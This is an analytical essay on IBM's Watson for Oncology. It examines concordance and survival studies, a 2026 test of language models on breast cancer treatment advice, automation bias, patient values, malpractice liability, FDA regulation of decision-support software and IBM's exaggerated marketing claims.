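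The researchers then used features such as cancer stage and age to pick out patients for whom the software's plan always matched the panel's. About 40% of the cases qualified. This is a sensible use of agreement, since the software would handle only routine cases, leaving the board more time for difficult ones. But the perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team built the selection rule and tested it on the same 213 patients. The panel had also seen the software's suggestions before reaching its consensus, which may have increased agreement. Several of the researchers were former IBM employees, and IBM paid for some of the data entry. Martin and colleagues called for prospective studies, which follow new patients over time, before any hospital used the software this way.

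The London study also measured how much doctors differ from one another. The same four specialists reviewed the cases in pairs before forming the panel. One pair matched the later consensus on the type of treatment in 93% of cases and the other in 82%. An agreement rate of 85% or 90% for software is hard to judge without comparable figures for doctors.

### Studies of survival

Three of the studies in Wu and colleagues' review looked at how long patients lived as well as agreement. All three found better survival among patients whose treatment matched the software's advice.

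*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studied 175 patients at a hospital in Wenzhou, China. Treatment matched Watson's recommendation in 67% of cases, and patients whose treatment did not match had about 2.8 times the risk of death at any given time. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied 235 gastric cancer patients in Qingdao. Average survival was 30.0 months where treatment matched and 16.4 months where it did not. The 250-case study from Shanghai, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, found 91% agreement and also reported longer survival in the matching group.

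Only these results connect the software's advice with patients' outcomes, and they are more favourable to IBM than most accounts of the product suggest. But they do not show that using the software helped anyone. In Wenzhou and Qingdao, the researchers ran it on the cases of patients who had already been treated, so both groups in the comparison had received the treatment their doctors chose.

Patients whose treatment matched the software's recommendation probably differed in other ways from those whose treatment did not. Doctors tend to depart from standard treatment when a patient is frail, has other illnesses or has advanced disease, and such patients die sooner whatever the software recommends. Wu and colleagues note this problem in the Wenzhou study, where patients with advanced cancer had both lower agreement and worse survival. Mao and colleagues and Tian and colleagues used statistical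 models to adjust for other risks, but a model can adjust only for what the hospital recorded. A trial that randomly assigned doctors or patients to groups with or without the software would avoid the problem, but Wu and colleagues' review includes no such trial of Watson for Oncology.

### Norden's verdict and the case against a trial

Norden co-authored early studies of the software from India, Thailand, Mexico and South Korea, and he promoted such work in public. His blog post *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, subtitled "Why Concordance Studies Matter", began with the value of a second opinion to cancer patients.

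Inside IBM, Norden was much more critical. STAT reported that in a 2017 slide presentation he described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Coiera had assumed that the flaw in the Manipal study was inadvertent. Norden's phrase suggests a more deliberate design, although STAT did not specify which studies or design features he meant.

In the June presentation, Norden wrote that sophisticated customers would want prospective evidence that the software improved compliance with guidelines, costs or the quality of care. He thought the current system was unlikely to affect any of these. He advised against a rigorous study at that point, calling it "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best" and warning that at worst it could seriously damage the business. The presentation shows that a senior doctor at IBM expected a poor result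 and treated the risk to sales as a reason not to test a product that hospitals were already using. Nobody ran a trial, so his expectation is not evidence that the software would have failed one.

Norden also argued that the software, like a parachute, did not need trials. Nobody needs a randomised trial to know that parachutes save lives, because the alternative is almost certain death and the benefit is enormous. The alternative to Watson for Oncology was usually treatment by an oncologist without it, and any benefit over that was likely to be small enough to need careful measurement. Norden's own slides included doubts that the system would improve care at all, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that its value was obvious.

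A better defence, which the Manipal researchers made themselves, is that treatment choice has no gold standard, meaning no independent way to establish the right answer. Keikes and colleagues agree that oncology lacks one. Researchers can check diagnostic software against cases where a reliable test has settled the diagnosis, but for many cancer patients no trial has compared the available treatments, and experts disagree. This is a good reason to start with expert opinion, but a trial can still compare survival, side effects and costs between groups without anyone knowing the right treatment for each patient. Tupasela and Di Nucci suggest following patients over many years, and note that the Nordic countries already keep cancer registries covering their whole populations.

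Researchers can also ask experts whether the software's advice was acceptable, which is a better question than whether it matched their choice. In the Thai study *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, an expert panel judged about 70% of the software's options to be identical to local practice or acceptable. This method gives credit for reasonable advice that differs from what the doctors did, but it still relies on expert opinion.

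Users claimed other benefits. Somashekhar said the software helped control costs at Manipal by eliminating bias and errors, but also that the study was not designed to test whose recommendations were better or how the software affected workflow. Zhou and colleagues suggest it could teach junior doctors, prevent calculation errors and spare patients from travelling between hospitals for advice. Even the disappointed Danish doctors thought it might help hospitals with less expertise. That is plausible, but such hospitals would also be the least able to notice bad advice, and concordance studies at major cancer centres did not test the idea. MRDM, a Dutch company that partnered with IBM, told STAT that it was interested in "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking", not in concordance. In 2018 it did not yet consider the software good enough.

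### A comparison from 2026

Researchers now test language models on the same task, and some of them have changed how they score the answers. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 72 real cases from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, with 18 from each stage of the disease. It tested the models alone and in setups that let a model search the literature or divide the work among several AI agents.

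They scored each answer against criteria specific to the case, 1,147 across all cases, rather than counting matches. Another AI system wrote the criteria. It had access to the decisions of the patient's doctors, which the models under test did not, and it also searched guidelines and research papers. Each criterion was worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer gained points for good recommendations and lost them for unsafe ones. A score of 1 meant all the available positive points and no penalties. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.594.

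An oncologist then checked every claim in ten answers from another leading system, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found 75 errors. The errors included 15 incorrect recommendations, 12 missing ones and 17 sound ones with wrong justifications. Two of the references did not exist.

This method avoids some of the faults of the Manipal study. A model could not score well just by including the doctors' choice in a long list, and the oncologist's review could expose bad reasoning behind a correct answer. But the main weakness remains, because the criteria drew on the decisions of one clinic. A model that proposed a better treatment than the clinic's doctors might have lost points for it. de Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that their standard may reflect local practice. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote the criteria, was also one of the models tested. Only one oncologist checked the answers, and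 the study did not measure patient outcomes.

The review also bears on the economic argument for such systems. The oncologist took an average of 95 minutes to check each case, while Manipal's doctors had taken 12 to 20 minutes to reach a decision themselves. A doctor in a busy clinic would not check every claim so thoroughly, but any time saved would depend on how much checking the doctor could safely skip.

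## Automation bias and who answers for bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice instead of checking and judging for oneself. A doctor who does this may act on bad advice without noticing. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes two kinds of mistake that result. An error of commission means following incorrect advice, such as giving bevacizumab to a bleeding patient because Watson for Oncology recommended it. An error of omission means failing to act because the software gave no prompt, such as never considering a suitable drug because it was missing from the software's list.

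Research on other decision-support tools has found that automation bias is common in medicine, both in experiments and in practice. According to Holm and colleagues, precautions can reduce it but not reliably remove it, and heavy workloads, time pressure and trust in the system make it worse. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, add that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system is usually right, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over.

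Di Nucci and colleagues worry that oncologists would pass on Watson's advice to patients without first judging whether it was plausible. They also object to a doctor defending a treatment by saying that Watson ranked it first, because patients can't question an absent computer as they can a doctor. A subtler danger is that doctors who get used to the software's advice may stop questioning it. Airlines have a similar problem, and sometimes ask pilots to land by hand to keep up the skill.

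They argue for delegating at most decision support to Watson, not the decision itself. In their closing summary, they mistakenly reverse this by mentioning decision-making before decision support and then recommending that only "the former" be delegated.

### How far doctors followed Watson

UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed the software's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to the STAT article that Scientific American reprinted. The figure seems to come from Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at a Thai hospital and whose company owned most of UB Songdo. Chen regarded this as a success, and it may have been, since a generalist with little cancer training could well do better by following MSK's specialists than by guessing. But the article gives no patient outcomes.

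Specialists relied on the software much less. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, STAT's reporters watched it recommend a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen, so the advice was redundant. The Copenhagen doctors did reject much of its advice, but they were testing the software on invented patients.

Gil Medical Center in South Korea put Watson's advice on a television screen in a room where five doctors met the patient. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, said this helped junior doctors challenge their seniors, who would find it humiliating to keep pushing a different treatment against the data on the screen. That embarrassment might well stop a stubborn senior doctor from making a mistake, but it could also stop an experienced doctor from overruling the software when it was wrong.

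Two studies by the same Chinese-led group give firmer evidence. In *Artificial intelligence treatment decision support for complex breast cancer among oncologists* (2019), Xu, Sepulveda and colleagues asked ten oncologists for advice on 1,977 difficult breast cancer cases without showing them the tool's answers. The Hospitalist identifies the tool as Watson for Oncology and notes that some of the researchers had ties to IBM. The doctors and the software agreed in 56% of cases. The doctors' advice followed the American NCCN guidelines in 96% of cases, compared with 82% for the software's advice.

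The 2019 paper does not report how often doctors changed their decisions, but a follow-up, *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support System on Treatment Decisions* (Xu, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2020), does. Ten oncologists gave their advice before and after seeing the software's options, and changed it for 105 of 1,977 patients, or 5%. The abstract does not name the software, but it was almost certainly Watson, because the number of cases, the number of doctors and several of the researchers are the same as in the 2019 paper.

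The two results suggest that these doctors were hard to sway. If they disagreed with the software in 44% of cases, or about 870, they changed their minds in at most 12% of those. Following the software every time would have lowered their adherence to the guidelines from 96% to 82%. Instead, adherence rose by 0.5%, so they seem to have been selective about which suggestions they took. More experienced oncologists were no less likely to change their advice than others.

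Doctors outside their own specialty behaved differently. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) used the records of 88 women with breast cancer at a New Jersey hospital. Three breast cancer specialists and ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers chose treatments for some of these cases, then chose again after seeing Watson's options.

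| Doctors | Case reviews | Decisions changed | Red-list choices before | Red-list choices after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer specialists | 78 | 6.4% | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Specialists in other solid tumours | 105 | 39.0% | 24.8% | 8.6% |
| Blood cancer specialists | 234 | 39.3% | 24.4% | 3.0% |

McNamara and colleagues, who included staff of IBM and of the data company Cota, describe the change among the non-specialists as an improvement, but they measured improvement by whether doctors moved towards Watson's own green and amber lists. After seeing the software's advice, the non-specialists chose from those lists in 95.3% of reviews and the breast cancer specialists in 88.5%. If the specialists' judgement is the better standard, some of the non-specialists may have followed the software too far. The comparison is rough because the groups did not all review the same cases. The doctors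 also saw Cota's data on similar patients' treatment and survival, which may have influenced them as much as Watson did.

In seven of the 88 cases, at least two of the three breast specialists disagreed with Watson. For one of these patients, an 85-year-old with cancer in five lymph nodes, Watson recommended hormone treatment, but all three specialists chose chemotherapy. The non-specialists' decisions in cases like hers would be the best evidence of automation bias, but McNamara and colleagues do not report them. A proper test would mix advice known to be wrong with sound advice and count how often doctors followed each. None of these studies did that, so they show how often Watson changed doctors' minds but not how often it misled them.

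### The patient's values

A doctor can check that Watson's advice is medically sound and still recommend a treatment the patient would not want. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argues that the software threatened shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together based on what matters to the patient. Watson ranked options by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. Someone with advanced cancer might prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects, but the ranking would not reflect that. McDougall also worries that doctors and patients would take the ranking as the right answer and not notice that it contained a value judgement. She proposes "value-flexible" software that can adjust its ranking to each patient's goals.

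McDougall's description of the ranking is incomplete, because the ranking also reflected the judgement of MSK's doctors. At the doctors' training session on bladder cancer, STAT's reporters noted that uncertainty about patients' preferences complicated many of the scenarios. This supports McDougall's argument, since a user could see a survival figure on the screen but not the trade-offs the doctors had made.

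Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, makes three objections. The first is that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning, which he considers less frightening. The distinction matters little here, because a ranking favours some values over others whatever technology produces it.

His second objection is that machine learning could personalise medicine better than overworked oncologists can, so an argument about AI in general should not depend on one version of one product. This is a fair but limited objection, because McDougall also thinks well-designed software could help patients, and it does not justify Watson for Oncology as hospitals used it.

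Di Nucci's third objection is that Watson gave advice and left the decision to the doctor and patient. He adds that doctors have always ranked options for patients, and he hopes that algorithms, being neutral, will reduce the pressure this puts on patients. The comparison with doctors is a good one, but Watson was not neutral, and its trainers openly defended their bias. Advice can also steer a decision without replacing it, as the non-specialists in New Jersey showed.

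Di Nucci ends with the more difficult problem that if software mixes a patient's wishes into its calculations, its advice may become opaque and no longer purely medical. One solution would be to show separate rankings for different goals, such as longest survival and fewest side effects, and let the patient choose between them.

McDougall and Di Nucci hold fairly similar views. McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that her view was not "technoapocalyptic" and that such systems bring both risks and opportunities. In a later chapter, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela accept much of her point and warn that when a company chooses disease-free survival as the goal, it makes a contested goal the default.

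In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes suggest settling part of the question by experiment. They borrow a measure from research on patient decision aids, such as leaflets that explain treatment options. Called value-congruence, it is how well a patient's chosen treatment fits what the patient cares about. Researchers could ask patients about their priorities, then compare how well their choices fit those priorities with and without Watson's list. Unlike concordance, this would measure agreement with the patient instead of with other doctors.

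### If a patient had bled

Suppose an American oncologist had followed Watson's advice to give bevacizumab to the 65-year-old man with lung cancer and serious bleeding, and the patient had then suffered a severe haemorrhage. Malpractice law varies by state, but to win a claim the patient would generally have to prove that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent oncologist and that this caused his injury.

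The doctor would be the easiest person to sue. Luxton (2019), in *Should Watson Be Consulted for a Second Opinion?*, describes a similar hypothetical, in which a doctor ignores information that should rule out a treatment because they assume Watson has already considered it. Luxton thinks the doctor could face a malpractice claim. Bevacizumab's label warned against the treatment, so the software's recommendation would be a poor excuse. Causation would be harder to prove, because the man was already bleeding and the defence could argue that he would have haemorrhaged anyway.

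Holm and colleagues think that a doctor who relies too much on generally accurate software is usually not negligent, unless the advice is obviously flawed. The bevacizumab recommendation falls under that exception. A subtler error, such as recommending an unnecessary taxane for a breast cancer patient, might not, and an injured patient could then have no negligent doctor to sue.

The hospital would usually be liable for an employed doctor's negligence, though many American doctors are independent contractors, which complicates such claims. The patient could also accuse the hospital itself of negligence, for example if it kept using the software after its own doctors had complained, or told staff to rely on it. If a nurse had left the bleeding out of the details entered into Watson, its recommendation might have been reasonable for the patient described, and the fault would lie largely with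 the hospital.

IBM could face a claim for negligence or for selling a defective product. The plaintiff could argue that a safer design was available, since simple rules that check prescriptions for known dangers were already in wide use, and could use Norden's slides to help show that IBM's managers knew of unsafe recommendations in 2017. IBM would probably answer that software is not legally a "product", and American courts have not been consistent on this. It could also invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer's duty is to warn the doctor, not the patient. The doctor already had the warning on the drug's label, so IBM could argue that its own warning would have made no difference.

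MSK would be harder to hold liable. Its doctors had never treated the man, so an ordinary malpractice claim would probably fail. His lawyers would have to persuade a court that specialists who train software owe a duty of care to patients at other hospitals. MSK could compare itself to a textbook author, but Watson, unlike a textbook, recommended drugs for particular patients. Much would depend on whether MSK's doctors had ranked the treatment themselves or IBM's software had wrongly generalised from their training cases.

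The Health Care Blog's *Hey Watson, Can I Sue You?* likens Watson to a medical resident, a doctor still in training. It favors malpractice law over product liability and proposes giving such software a legal status akin to personhood. The comparison fits in that a senior doctor is supposed to supervise both, but a resident, unlike Watson, has a job and usually insurance. Holm and colleagues point out that nobody knows what negligence would mean for software. Equally accurate systems can make mistakes on different patients, so a disagreement between them does not prove negligence.

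Holm and colleagues prefer no-fault compensation, which pays patients for unexpected harm from treatment without requiring them to prove negligence. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. It covers injuries that are not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment, taking the patient's existing condition into account. Under such a scheme, the patient would not have to work out whether the doctor, the hospital, IBM or MSK was to blame.

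Even so, the man in this example might struggle to claim. Haemorrhage is a known risk of bevacizumab, but he was bleeding before he received it, so an official would still have to decide whether the treatment had caused an injury beyond what his illness would explain. Holm and colleagues acknowledge that no-fault schemes tend to cost more because more patients qualify, and that critics argue they do less to deter carelessness. The second objection is serious here because a lawsuit could force IBM to disclose internal documents, while a simple payout would not. Holm and colleagues suggest letting the compensation fund recover money from developers whose systems were at fault, which would keep some pressure on them to be careful.

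### IBM's lobbying and the FDA

No regulator had to approve Watson for Oncology before American hospitals bought it, and IBM had worked to keep it that way. In 2013, IBM vice president Zachary Lemnios told a House subcommittee that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules mostly predated modern information technology, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM lobbies Congress to ease FDA regulations on Watson*. By January 2015 the company had been lobbying for two years, Bloomberg News reported in *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* (2015). IBM argued that Watson was not a device like a pacemaker and should not need lengthy clinical trials. Fierce Biotech's *How should IBM's Jeopardy-winning Watson be regulated?* puts one year's lobbying at $5 million, though this may include IBM's lobbying on other subjects.

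Eric Topol, a genomics professor who used Watson in research, told Bloomberg that such tools did not need the same regulation as traditional devices because doctors made the final diagnosis. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, wanted clinical trials. Topol's argument depends on doctors checking the tools' advice, and automation bias undermines that checking.

Congress largely took IBM's side. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The software must meet four conditions:

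1. It does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The FDA published new guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the older guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added restrictions not in the law. The main change is that the FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets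 the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows companies how the FDA interprets the law.

Watson for Oncology would probably meet the first three conditions today. It worked from typed or extracted findings, not scans. CITI Program, a provider of research training, lists prioritised treatment options as an example of what typically satisfies the third condition. The new leniency towards single recommendations would make little difference to Watson, because it usually offered several options.

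The fourth condition is the doubtful one, because the articles Watson displayed were not the source of its recommendations. Taewoo Kang, for example, could read the study shown with a taxane recommendation and still not learn why Watson had recommended a taxane. IBM would have had a better case if, as Norden proposed, it had labelled MSK's own preferences as such.

The condition also depends on the software's intended use. IBM could plausibly claim the exemption for experienced oncologists, who needed Watson least, by saying it never meant them to rely primarily on the software. That would be harder to say about a clinic with no oncologists. Chen told STAT that the Mongolian hospital was "the kind of thing that IBM is dreaming about", and the FDA might well regard a product sold in the United States for that purpose as a device.

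### Exaggerated claims as deception

Raji and colleagues propose using consumer protection law against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The agency would not have to prove that a patient was injured or that any treatment was wrong.

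IBM's statement that the software compared patients with "thousands of historical cases" would be easier to challenge than its prediction that doctors would "revolt" if they lost Watson. The prediction is ordinary sales talk, while the statement is a factual claim that investigators could check against the training records. IBM might reply that the training had begun with historical cases in 2014, so investigators would need to establish how many of those cases still influenced the 2017 product.

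There is good evidence that customers misunderstood what they were buying. Robert Garrett, chief executive of the New Jersey hospital group Hackensack Meridian Health, told STAT that Watson's database contained how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. His group was already using a version of the software when he said this, which weakens any argument by IBM that hospital groups have experts who can ask questions before signing a contract. An order to correct the claims could have let hospitals know whose advice they were buying, though it would not have compensated an injured patient.
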